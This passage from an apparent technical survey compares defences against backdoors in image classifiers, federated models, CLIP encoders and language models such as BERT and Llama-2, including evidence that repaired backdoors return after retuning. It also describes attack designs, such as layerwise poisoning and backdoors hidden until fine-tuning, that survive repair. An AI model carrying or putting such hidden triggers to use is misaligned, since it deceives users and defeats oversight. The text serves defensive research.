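2. **Clip the activations.** A trigger often pushes some neurons to unusually high values, so the defender sets upper limits $z_l$ on the activations $a_l$ of each layer $l$ and replaces $a_l$ with $\min(a_l, z_l)$. To choose the limits, the defender minimises
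$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\|\bar F(x) - F(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_l \|z_l\|$$
over the $N$ selected images, where $F$ gives the original model's scores and $\bar F$ gives the clipped model's. The first term keeps the scores on these images the same, and the second pushes the limits down.
3. **Tune the head.** The defender trains only the head on the selected images. Half of the loss is the symmetric cross-entropy. The other half encourages the model to give the same prediction for an image and for an altered copy, such as a flipped or brighter one.

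The backbone's weights stay fixed throughout, but clipping changes the features that reach the head, so PAD-FT is not a pure test of head-only repair. But Xu and colleagues report results before and after the third step. The table gives percentages averaged over BadNets, Blended and WaNet, on PreActResNet18.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Accuracy before | After clipping | After head tuning | Attack success before | After clipping | After head tuning |
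|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 92.03 | 83.70 | 85.20 | 96.83 | 25.59 | 7.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 92.52 | 85.73 | 83.19 | 96.27 | 11.69 | 8.77 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 69.24 | 62.43 | 54.18 | 95.13 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 70.64 | 66.71 | 61.95 | 89.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, head tuning lowered attack success by 18 points and recovered some of the accuracy lost to clipping. On CIFAR-100, clipping alone had already removed the backdoors, and head tuning mainly lowered accuracy. The worst case was the Blended attack at 10% poisoning. Accuracy fell from 69.43% to 62.90% after clipping and then to 50.56% after head tuning, which reduced attack success only from 0.44% to 0.29%.

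The number of images per class may explain much of the difference between the datasets. Xu and colleagues selected 2,500 images for each, which is 250 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100. Their selection rule also favours images that the model already classifies with confidence. The head learns little from such images about where the boundary between two similar classes should lie.

The rule may also select poisoned images, because a backdoored model assigns them to the target class with near certainty, which makes their loss low. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-100, the target class has about 5,000 poisoned images and 500 genuine ones, so a random choice of 25 from this class would include about 23 poisoned ones. Xu and colleagues do not report how many poisoned images their rule selected, but they suspect that larger selections contain more. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, selecting 4,000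 images instead of 2,500 lowered accuracy from 85.34% to 82.02% and raised attack success from 6.62% to 10.96%.

However, poisoned images in the target class can't account for the whole loss on CIFAR-100. Each class makes up 1% of the test images, so the 12.3-point loss in the Blended case must involve at least 13 classes. Overfitting across many classes is a more likely cause. Tuning the whole network on the same images might have overfitted even more, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

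### Malware classifiers

*PBP* trained different parts of the same malware classifiers on the same clean data. With a clean set 10% as large as the training set, every tuning method kept accuracy on Android apps within 0.15 points of its starting value, whether it trained the head, the backbone or the whole network, so freezing the backbone offered no advantage.

Whether the earlier layers were frozen mattered a great deal when only about 1,000 clean apps, or 1% of the training set, were available. The table gives percentages for two poisoning rates and two sizes of clean set.

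| Poisoning rate | Clean set | Head: accuracy | Head: attack success | Backbone under a random head: accuracy | Backbone under a random head: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 98.59 | 99.38 | 83.12 | 1.84 |
| 2% | 2% | 98.67 | 98.86 | 97.84 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 1% | 98.63 | 100 | 77.66 | 97.62 |
| 5% | 2% | 98.60 | 100 | 97.87 | 0.00 |

Head tuning preserved accuracy with even the smallest clean set, but it never removed the backdoor. Training the backbone under a random head severely reduced accuracy with 1% clean data. With 2%, it lowered accuracy by less than one point and removed both backdoors almost completely. Doubling a very small clean set may therefore help a defender more than freezing the backbone to protect accuracy. But with 5% poisoning and a 10% clean set, the same repair left attack success at 56.09%.

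Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this dataset because about 90% of the apps are harmless. A program that labeled every app harmless would score about 90%, well above the two worst results in the table. Before any repair, the model trained with 0.5% poisoning detected only 89.29% of malware despite an overall accuracy of 98.53%.

The *PBP* method, which reverses the training updates for suspicious neurons, lowered that model's attack success to 3.83% and its accuracy to 96.76%. The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to harmless apps being flagged as malware. If so, the share of harmless apps flagged rose from roughly 0.8% to 2.8%, which could annoy users far more than one would expect from a 1.8-point loss. Another 20 epochs of ordinary training on the clean data raised accuracy to 98.18% and attack success to 5.73%.

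Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable for the Windows programs, where the trigger imitates harmless software. Even a model with no backdoor labelled 70.19% of triggered malware as harmless. Head tuning kept accuracy at about 99% but did not weaken the backdoor.

### The size and balance of the clean set

Head-only repair can work with few images when there are only ten classes. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues' natural-gradient repair reduced accuracy from 92.96% to 88.32% with 500 clean images and to 86.82% with 50, or about five per class. Using 500 images instead of 50 therefore recovered only 1.5 of the 6.14 percentage points lost.

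The number of images per class doesn't by itself predict how much clean accuracy is lost. Min and colleagues lost none on average on GTSRB using the natural gradient and fewer than 20 images per class, but they lost 15 points on CIFAR-100 with 25 per class. A few examples may represent a class of road signs better because signs of one type look much alike, while photographs of one kind of animal or object vary widely. The two tests also used different networks and training settings.

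None of the five papers reports accuracy for each class after a head-only repair, so damage to a single class could have gone unnoticed. CIFAR-10 has ten equally sized classes, so if no class improved, accuracy in one class could have fallen by up to ten times the overall drop. That would be up to 3.3 points for the 0.33-point drop that Min and colleagues reported with ordinary head tuning, and up to 33 points for the 3.33-point drop that Karim and colleagues reported.

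## Whether a backdoor left in the earlier layers can return

A repaired model can have a low attack success rate and still detect the trigger. In the toy network, setting the head's yellow-square weight to 0 stops the attack, but the early layers still switch on $h_3$ whenever a yellow square appears. If later training restores the link between that feature and the speed-limit class, the backdoor works again.

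A little fine-tuning might bring the attack back. Suppose a user fine-tunes the repaired network on new data that include one stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit". The network gives that label a probability of about 2%, so the error is large. Because $h_3$ is 1, the gradient acts directly on the weights attached to it. At a learning rate of 0.5, about five steps on that image would restore the attack even if no other weight changed. In a clean network, $h_3$ is 0 on the same image, so those weights would not change until an early layer had learned to detect the yellow square.

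### How quickly repaired models relearn

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on real networks in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They used BackdoorBench to plant BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent backdoors, then repaired the models with five published methods. One was Feature Shift Tuning (FST), an earlier method from the group most of them belong to. Another, BTI-DBF, reconstructs an approximate trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

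They then retrained each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images, nearly all clean. On CIFAR-10, these included one poisoned image for Blended, two for label-consistent, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. The original attack had used 2,500 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 5%. For comparison, they retrained two other models the same way: one that had never had a backdoor, and one repaired by training on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which a defender normally could not do. The table gives attack success rates in percent for ResNet-18, averaged over the four attacks.

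| Model | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| Implicit adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 |

The attack success rate after a repair did not reliably predict the rate after retuning. FST had the lowest rate of the five published methods after repair but the second-highest after retuning. The clean model shows that so few poisoned images could not have created these backdoors in a model that had none. Min and colleagues used so few because ten BadNets images would have noticeably raised the attack success rate of a clean model too.

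Retuning did not restore every backdoor. In a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU, it raised the attack success rate of BadNets only to 17.94%. In a ResNet-18 trained with 1% of its data poisoned and repaired by neuron pruning, the success rate of Blended stayed at 0.82%.

All five methods can change weights throughout the network, so being able to change the earlier layers does not by itself prevent a backdoor from returning. We expect a head-only repair to do at least as badly, because it leaves the backbone as the attacker trained it, but nobody seems to have tested one this way. Retuning also changed the whole network, so we cannot tell from the results which layers had kept the backdoor. We could learn more by retuning only the head. If the backdoor returned as fast, the backbone must still have been detecting the trigger.

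### Looking for the trigger inside repaired models

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked at the layers more directly. They identified the neurons in each layer that respond most to the trigger, and compared how those neurons behave in the backdoored model $A$, the repaired model $D$ and a clean model $C$. If $S_{D,A}^l$ is the similarity between $D$ and $A$ at layer $l$ on triggered images, their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over $N$ layers:

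$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^l - S_{C,A}^l}{S_{A,A}^l - S_{C,A}^l}$$

The coefficient is 0 for a model that responds like the clean one and 1 for a model that responds like the backdoored one. It stayed well above 0 after the repairs the researchers examined, and was notably high for FST. They think FST mainly interrupts the backdoor's signal by re-initialising the head, while methods closer to adversarial training change more of the earlier layers.

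This seems to conflict with the 2023 paper on FST, where maps of the features showed triggered images leaving the target class. Both observations could be correct. The features of a triggered stop sign may move back towards those of other stop signs while some neurons still respond to the trigger, and a small change to the head could then cause the network to use those neurons again.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also found that slightly altered triggers could reactivate the backdoors without any change to the model. An attacker with full knowledge of the repaired model could raise the average success rate after FST from 2.40% to 96.49%. An attacker who could only query the model reached 55.27%.

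The procedure used to reactivate backdoors in repaired models also worked on many attempts against clean models, which had no backdoor. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the procedure succeeded 61.72% of the time on clean models and 79.31% on repaired ones, averaged over four combinations of network and dataset. When the attacker could only query the model, it succeeded 56.98% of the time on clean models and 59.93% on repaired ones, using PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Much of the apparent reactivation may therefore come from the ordinary vulnerability of neural networks to small, carefully chosen changes in their input.

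Min and colleagues ran a similar test and tried to rule out this explanation. Their first altered triggers also worked on clean models, so they added a term to the optimisation to discourage this. The resulting triggers raised attack success on repaired models by 66.13 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. Triggers specific to repaired models therefore exist, but the difference between repaired and clean models is partly a result of the added term.

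### The path back to the backdoored model

To find out why the real trigger gave a lasting repair, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model $W_1$ with those of the backdoored model $W_0$ it came from:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

At $t = 0.5$, every weight is the average of its values in the repaired and backdoored models. These two models respond differently to triggered images, so the attack success rate must change somewhere along the path, and where it changes matters. For the model repaired with the real trigger, the attack kept failing until the backdoored model contributed more than 80% of the mixture. For the other repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model's share exceeded half.

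Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored one. Training stops moving the model away once the attack fails, and a few steps in the wrong direction are enough to bring the backdoor back.

For a head-only repair, we can work out the path exactly. The backbone is the same at both ends, so an image has the same features all the way along, and its scores mix in the same proportions as the heads. Suppose the target class leads by $m_0$ on a triggered image in the backdoored model and trails by $m_1$ after the repair. Its lead in the mixture is $(1-t)m_0 - t\,m_1$, so the attack returns when

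$$t < \frac{m_0}{m_0 + m_1}$$

In the toy network, the speed-limit class leads by 6 before the repair and trails by 4 after it. The attack returns once $t$ falls below 0.6, which is when the backdoored head makes up more than 40% of the mixture. For the attack to stay blocked until $t = 0.2$, as it did in the model repaired with the real trigger, the speed-limit class would have to trail by 24 after the repair. Training on clean images does little to produce such a wide margin.

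### Path-Aware Minimization

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model further along this path. It solves

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}\!\left(f\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|};\, x\right),\, y\right)\right]$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\rho$ is a step size. In practice:

1. BTI-DBF reconstructs an approximate trigger, and the defender adds it to clean images without changing their labels.
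2. The defender moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model.
3. At that point, the defender computes the gradient of the loss on both the clean and the altered images.
4. The defender applies this gradient to $W$ itself, not to the shifted weights, and repeats from step 2.

The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, so the error there is larger, and training continues after $W$ itself has stopped responding to the trigger. The published algorithm starts with $W = W_0$, where the step direction is undefined, so an implementation has to handle the first step differently.

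On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, attack success averaged 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after retuning. After retuning, it was 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, although the paper's text puts the average below 4.5% on all three datasets. PAM lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Two further tests support the distance explanation. For the Blended attack, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered attack success after retuning from 33.29% to 0.30%. It also lowered clean accuracy after the repair from 94.03% to 91.99%. The direction of the step also matters. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes its gradient at a shifted point too, but it shifts towards higher loss instead of towards the backdoored model. With the same reconstructed triggers, it left attack success at 96.5% after retuning.

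A defender would have to choose $\rho$ without knowing the attack. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and label-consistent attacks. They suggest choosing a value that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold, such as 92%.

### A harder test in 2026

PAM did much worse when another group tested it against more attacks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. They also tested their own method, BI-BAU, which trains the whole network on images altered to activate the backdoor while still looking like their true class. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

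| Repair | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 0.44 | 10.04 |
| BI-BAU | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| PAM | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49 | 68.33 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 10.83 | 77.73 |

PAM prevented the backdoor from returning for some attacks, including SSBA, whose attack success rate was 1.90%. It failed against attacks whose triggers are hard to separate from ordinary features. The success rate was 82.50% for Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection, and 69.62% for SIG. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute these failures to the reconstructed triggers, because BTI-DBF struggles with attacks of this kind. That explains the BadNets result less easily. The BadNets success rate returned to 58.10% after PAM in their study, but only to 3.90% in the original paper. The two studies used different backdoored models,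 with clean accuracies of 90.00% and 94.04%, respectively.

Even repairs made with the real trigger did not always last, since Refool's success rate rose back to 70.80%. Networks may simply learn Refool quickly from a few examples. BI-BAU kept Refool's success rate at 11.60%, but lowered clean accuracy by about six points on average over the ten attacks.

It is hard to say when a backdoor is gone. Zhu, Wei and colleagues define complete unlearning as giving the same outputs as a clean model on clean and triggered inputs. The toy network meets this definition once its yellow-square weight is 0, because its scores then match the clean network's on every sign, but it would still relearn the attack in a few steps.

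They also measured the backdoor existence coefficient, which shows how closely a model's internal responses resemble the backdoored model's. On their transformed scale, a clean model scores 0.5 and a backdoored model scores 0.73. For BadNets, the model repaired by neuron pruning scored 0.62, so it still resembled the backdoored model, but retuning raised attack success only to 3.60%. The model repaired by shared adversarial unlearning scored 0.17, which means less resemblance than a clean model has, yet retuning raised attack success to 96.90%. For this attack at least, traces of the trigger in the earlier layers did not predict whether the backdoor would return.

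*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar relearning in a much larger model that handles both images and text. As few as 50 poisoned samples restored high attack success after existing defences had been applied. The backdoor returned considerably more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the attack had taken over.

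### Poisoning only the shared backbone

In the retuning tests, someone has to train the repaired model on poisoned data again. An attacker who has shaped the features well enough may not need this retraining. FedRep and Simple-Tuning depend on honest clients having heads that do not connect the trigger to the target class. In *BapFL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can defeat this protection by poisoning only the clients' shared backbone.

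The simulation had 50 clients, two of them malicious, and each client kept its last layers private. The attack succeeded 94.21% of the time on MNIST, 80.93% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.89% on CIFAR-10. The earlier layers give triggered images features close to those of the target class, so even an honest client's last layers mislabel them.

On CIFAR-10, the clients shared only the first six of the network's 11 layers, and the attack still worked even though the attacker could not change the other five. Differences between the clients' data gave more protection, and attack success fell to 18.25% when each client had a very different mixture of classes.

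Ye and colleagues tested several defences on MNIST. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of their attack and an ordinary one, in which malicious clients poison their data and train normally.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | BapFL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.36 | 94.21 |
| Full fine-tuning | 11.80 | 94.63 |
| Simple-Tuning | 5.05 | 88.65 |
| Median of the clients' updates | 6.74 | 46.79 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.47 | 9.18 |

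Simple-Tuning replaces the head, so its failure is strong evidence that the problem lay in the features. The full fine-tuning result is weaker evidence about repairing the whole network, because full fine-tuning started from the existing weights and ran for only 20 iterations, compared with 200 for Simple-Tuning. The comparison also did not include any method designed to move the features, such as FST.

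Only Multi-Krum, in which the server averages just the client updates that lie closest together, worked well. It kept three of the five updates in each round, which matched the number of honest clients, but a real server would not know that number. When Ye and colleagues adapted the attack to make its updates less conspicuous, it succeeded 70.60% of the time against Multi-Krum.

#### A defence that gives each client its own backbone

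Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BDPFL*, responded with a defence in which every client trains two complete models, exchanging one with the server and keeping the other private. The two models learn from each other through distillation, in which one model is trained to match another's outputs. The private model can therefore benefit from other clients' data without copying the shared backbone's weights.

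Distillation can pass on a backdoor too. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues assume that triggers have more effect in deeper layers, so they weight layer $l$ by $1/(1+\gamma l)$ when comparing the models' intermediate results. With $\gamma = 1$, the first layer has a weight of 0.5 and the ninth 0.1. They compare heatmaps that show which parts of an image led to a prediction, because a backdoored model's heatmap may concentrate on the trigger.

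The defence reduced BapFL's success rate from 96.17% to 2.14% on MNIST and from 63.89% to 1.25% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.46% to 80.27%. Against a different attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 14.73% without the heatmaps and 2.45% with them.

It is less clear whether the layer weights work as intended. According to the paper's text, they limit what the private model learns from the shared one, but the published equations put them in the shared model's loss. The defence acts throughout training, so it does not show that anyone could repair a poisoned backbone afterwards. Its success fits the view that a private head alone is too little protection, since each honest client ends up with its own backbone.

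### Backdoors in pre-trained encoders

The same problem arises when someone downloads a pre-trained backbone, usually called an encoder in this setting, and adds a head for a new task. Gu and colleagues saw a weaker form of it in their Swedish road-sign network in 2017.

Later attackers designed backdoors to survive the replacement of a model's head. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes the Latent Backdoor attack, which placed its backdoor in encoder layers that the attacker expected the user to freeze. Fine-tuning the whole model can weaken or erase such a backdoor by overwriting the features it depends on, so attackers then developed versions meant to survive that too.

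Replacing the head was not enough in more recent tests either. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) considers users whose encoder and training data are both poisoned. In several tests on a new task, the backdoors in the encoders succeeded at least 73% of the time without a defence and less than 10% of the time with the paper's own defence. One encoder had been trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the new task was to classify the 43 types of road sign in GTSRB, so the old head could not have been reused.

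Many attacks that survive fine-tuning leave visible signs in the released encoder. But *Poison-then-Hide* describes an attack that suppresses the backdoor before release, which then becomes active only when the user fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning all the layers is therefore no longer a safe default. A test of the downloaded encoder can also miss the backdoor, so a user would have to test the model again after adapting it.

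### Directions that every trained network contains

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, argue that an attacker may be able to build a backdoor from features the network already has. A network that distinguishes ships from trucks must have a direction in its feature space that leads from one to the other. An attacker can strengthen the network's response along that direction, then craft a trigger that shifts an image's features the same way.

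The experiments used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with four image datasets and 16 pairs of classes in all. On average, the triggers made the altered models classify 93% of source-class images as the target class, compared with 53% for the unaltered models. The gap varied widely. For ships and trucks on ResNet-18, the rates were 93% and 33%. For cars and trucks on the transformer, they were 95% and 91%, so the planted change added almost nothing there.

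Pruning, weight clipping and adding noise to the weights each left most of these backdoors working when the defender would accept losing at most five points of clean accuracy. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test can tell an altered model from a clean one. They also assume that the defender has no clean model for comparison.

The altered models differ from the clean ones only in the output layer, so training a new output layer from random weights would remove everything the attacker planted. None of these defences did this. The direction from ships to trucks would remain, because the network needs it to classify ordinary images, and the trigger would probably still work about as often as it does on a clean model.

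If this is right, no repair can remove every way a small pattern might change a prediction, even if the attack success rate for one trigger falls to zero. Complete removal can then only be judged against a clean model. The repaired network should respond no more strongly than the clean one to the trigger and its variants, and should relearn the attack no faster. The model repaired with the real trigger passed the 2024 retuning test by this standard, with 2.2% against the clean model's 2.7%, but the test covered only four attacks.

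## Whether the answer holds for transformers and language models

Most of the experiments so far used small convolutional networks that classify images. Language models and many newer image models are transformers. A transformer that classifies its input still has a head in the sense used above, but the output layer of a transformer that writes text serves a different purpose.

### Blocks, the residual stream and the output layer

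A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several "attention heads" in parallel (these have nothing to do with the classification head). The feed-forward part, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. If $h_i$ is a token's vector after block $i$, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the outputs of the block's attention and MLP, then

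$$h_i = h_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Whatever an early block adds stays in the total unless a later block cancels it, so a signal from block 3 can reach the output even if no later block uses it. ResNets have similar shortcuts but change the dimensions of their activations several times, whereas a single stream runs through a whole transformer.

A transformer classifier applies the usual formula, $z = Wh + b$, to a final vector and gets one score per class. A language model uses much the same formula to score every token in its vocabulary, adds one of the likely tokens to the text, and repeats the process. Meta's language model Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its output layer has about 131 million weights, compared with 5,120 in ResNet-18's ten-class head.

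### Classifiers built on transformers

The arguments about heads and separability don't depend on how the backbone computes the features, so they also apply to transformer classifiers. The test for an unusually high average weight in the target row is an exception, because a transformer's features can usually be negative.

The repair experiments also match the earlier results. On Swin transformers, Feature Shift Tuning removed backdoors that head-only repair with the natural gradient often left active.

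A defender who fine-tunes every layer of a transformer may still leave the lower ones almost as the attacker made them. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, built an attack around this weakness. They planted backdoors in BERT, an early language transformer that users fine-tune into a classifier. Ordinary poisoning computes the loss from the last layer's output, and they argued that it therefore alters mainly the upper layers, which the user's fine-tuning then overwrites. Their attack computes a loss at every layer $i$:

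$$\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(F(\hat h_i),\, t\big) + \ell\big(F(h_i),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat h_i$ and $h_i$ are the features of triggered and clean text, $F$ is one classifier shared by all the layers, $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the correct label. The published equation pairs the target class with the clean text, evidently by mistake. The loss forces even the lowest layers to respond to the trigger.

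The table gives the percentage of triggered texts from other classes that the model put in the target class after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Task | No backdoor | Ordinary poisoning | Layerwise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 8.9 | 12.0 | 56.5 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 8.6 | 17.7 | 44.0 |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.4 | 33.6 | 48.4 |
| Spam (Lingspam) | 0.7 | 82.1 | 81.2 |

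The advantage depended on the learning rate. At 0.00002, a common rate for BERT, ordinary backdoors survived too. The film-review results come from a rate five times higher, which removed most of the ordinary backdoors.

To see where the backdoor had survived, Li and colleagues classified texts using the features from each layer of the fine-tuned model. The backdoor had weakened only in the top few layers. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers, although they measured predictions and features, not weights. If they are right, tuning only the head or the top layers would be a particularly poor response to this attack.

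### Vision transformers in image-text models

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify images, a user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the description whose vector is most similar to the image's. The text vectors serve as the rows of $W$, so there is no separately trained head to repair.

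Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, repair CLIP models with a backdoor in the image encoder. In their main tests, the attacker poisoned 0.3% of 500,000 image-caption pairs to make triggered images match "mushroom". The repair has three steps:

1. Find the target class. The defender computes a single perturbation that makes the model misclassify images in general, adds it to many images and sees which class gains the most. For BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, the share of images classified as "mushroom" rose by 97 percentage points.
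2. Reconstruct a trigger that pulls images towards the target's text vector while changing their appearance and features as little as possible.
3. Find the layers and neurons that respond most to this trigger, and train only those neurons to respond the same way with and without it. A second term in the loss keeps the similarity between clean images and texts close to its original value.

To choose the layers in step 3, Sun and colleagues compare the average activations $\mu$ of each layer on clean and triggered images:

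$$d = \frac{\|\mu_{clean} - \mu_{triggered}\|}{\|\mu_{clean}\|}$$

If a trigger changed a layer's average activations from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the layer would score 1/5, or 0.2. A layer is selected if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all layers. The table shows the layers selected for BadCLIP. ViT stands for vision transformer, and the blocks are numbered from 0 to 11.

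| Image encoder | Parts scored | Threshold | Parts selected, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4 stages | 0.991 | last stage (1.380) |
| ResNet-101 | 4 stages | 0.854 | last stage (1.182) |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks | 0.292 | block 3 (0.342), block 4 (0.325), block 5 (0.300) |
| ViT-B/32 | 12 blocks | 0.330 | block 3 (0.378), block 4 (0.361) |

In the ResNets, the last stage scored far higher than the other three, none of which exceeded 0.18. Sun and colleagues call this stage the final layer, but it is a group of convolutional layers, not the head. The result therefore fits Jebreel and colleagues' finding that triggers are most visible in the second half of a convolutional network, and it doesn't support repairing only the head.

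The vision transformers had no such peak. Block 3 of ViT-B/32 scored only 1.5 times its network's average, compared with three times for the last stage of ResNet-50. The formula may also partly explain why the later blocks scored lower. A residual stream often grows as each block adds to it, so a trigger signal of constant size would make up a shrinking share of the total.

The next table compares the repair with ordinary fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs. It gives ImageNet accuracy and BadCLIP's attack success rate, both in percent.

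| Image encoder | No repair: accuracy | No repair: attack | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack | InverTune: accuracy | InverTune: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.32 | 98.36 | 54.16 | 86.03 | 55.25 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-101 | 59.17 | 83.17 | 56.85 | 58.29 | 55.76 | 1.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.78 | 99.90 | 63.01 | 83.75 | 59.80 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B/32 | 60.97 | 99.23 | 54.72 | 91.61 | 54.83 | 0.17 |

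InverTune removed the backdoor from all four encoders, but it lowered the transformers' accuracy by six to seven points and the ResNets' by only three to four.

It isn't clear how much the choice of layers contributed, because Sun and colleagues didn't try tuning other blocks. The reconstructed trigger mattered a lot. When they skipped step 2 and tuned a ResNet-50 with the perturbation from step 1, attack success averaged 53% across six attacks, compared with less than 1% for the full method.

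They also mapped the image features of a model with a BadCLIP backdoor. Triggered images formed a separate cluster from images of real mushrooms, even though their vectors were close to the text vector for "mushroom". A new classifier trained on these frozen image features might therefore be able to separate the two groups, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Language models: MLPs or attention

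Backdoors in language models can do more than change a label. A trigger phrase may make a model insult the user, refuse harmless requests or comply with dangerous ones.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, looked for the backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 blocks. They undid the weight changes that poisoned training had made to some parts of the network and checked whether the trigger still worked. This resembles layer substitution, with the model from before the attack as the clean copy. They found that:

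- Undoing every change to the attention layers left the backdoor working.
- Undoing every change to the MLPs removed it.
- Undoing the MLP changes in a run of consecutive blocks removed it only if the run was at least 12 blocks long. If they also undid the attention changes in those blocks, four to six blocks were enough.
- Moving the MLP changes to different blocks left it working.

Li and Kim conclude that many MLPs redundantly store the link between trigger and behaviour, and that attention amplifies the trigger's signal. They also claim that a change in any single block can activate the backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with their third result, because undoing the changes in 12 blocks leaves 20 altered MLPs, which should have kept the backdoor working. They report only whether the backdoor persisted in each test, not its success rate.

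The idea that MLPs matter most goes back to *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023). According to Li and Kim, it covered models with up to 355 million parameters and emphasised the early MLPs and the vectors representing the trigger words. In Li and Kim's much larger models, undoing the changes to the early layers was not enough.

#### Repairing the MLPs

Li and Kim's repair starts by planting six more backdoors, each with its own trigger and behaviour, in separate copies of the suspect model. For each backdoored copy, they train another copy on the same clean data without the poisoned examples, and subtract its weights from those of the backdoored copy. They then score each MLP channel (a group of weights belonging to one hidden neuron) by how much the poisoning changed it and how consistent the change was across the six backdoors. They replace the highest-scoring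 3% of channels in the 7B model, or 8% in the 13B model, with random weights and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over five attacks.

| Model and planted behaviour | No repair | Full fine-tuning | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, negative sentiment | 28.16 | 29.96 | 2.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 82.01 | 82.66 | 6.67 |
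| Llama-2-13B, negative sentiment | 52.37 | 52.18 | 3.20 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 87.75 | 87.82 | 26.46 |

(The paper prints 84.75 for the last unrepaired model, but the five individual rates average 87.75.)

Full fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoor, as with many image classifiers at low poisoning rates. Replacing a small share of the MLP channels before fine-tuning made it much more effective. But the evidence that all backdoors share a "signature" is weaker than the evidence that the repair works. In one test, the attack still succeeded 10.26% of the time when channels were chosen only by the size of the change, about the same as with the combined score (10.66%), but 77.04% of the time when they were chosen only by consistency.

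*Plato's Form* also locates the backdoor before repairing the model. Its method compares each layer of the suspect model with a prototype built from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses only the components that match. A model without a backdoor matches the prototype weakly, so the repair changes it little. But someone has to assemble the model pairs first.

#### The evidence for attention heads

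Other researchers find the backdoor in the attention heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes heads in backdoored models that attend to the trigger's tokens far more than comparable heads in clean models do.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built HTell, tested whether such heads cause the behaviour in *Backdoor Attribution*. They gave a backdoored model clean prompts and replaced one attention head's output at a time with that head's average output on triggered prompts. A head scored highly if the replacement made the attacker's text more likely. They then switched off the 32 highest-scoring heads (about 3% of the total) on triggered prompts. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

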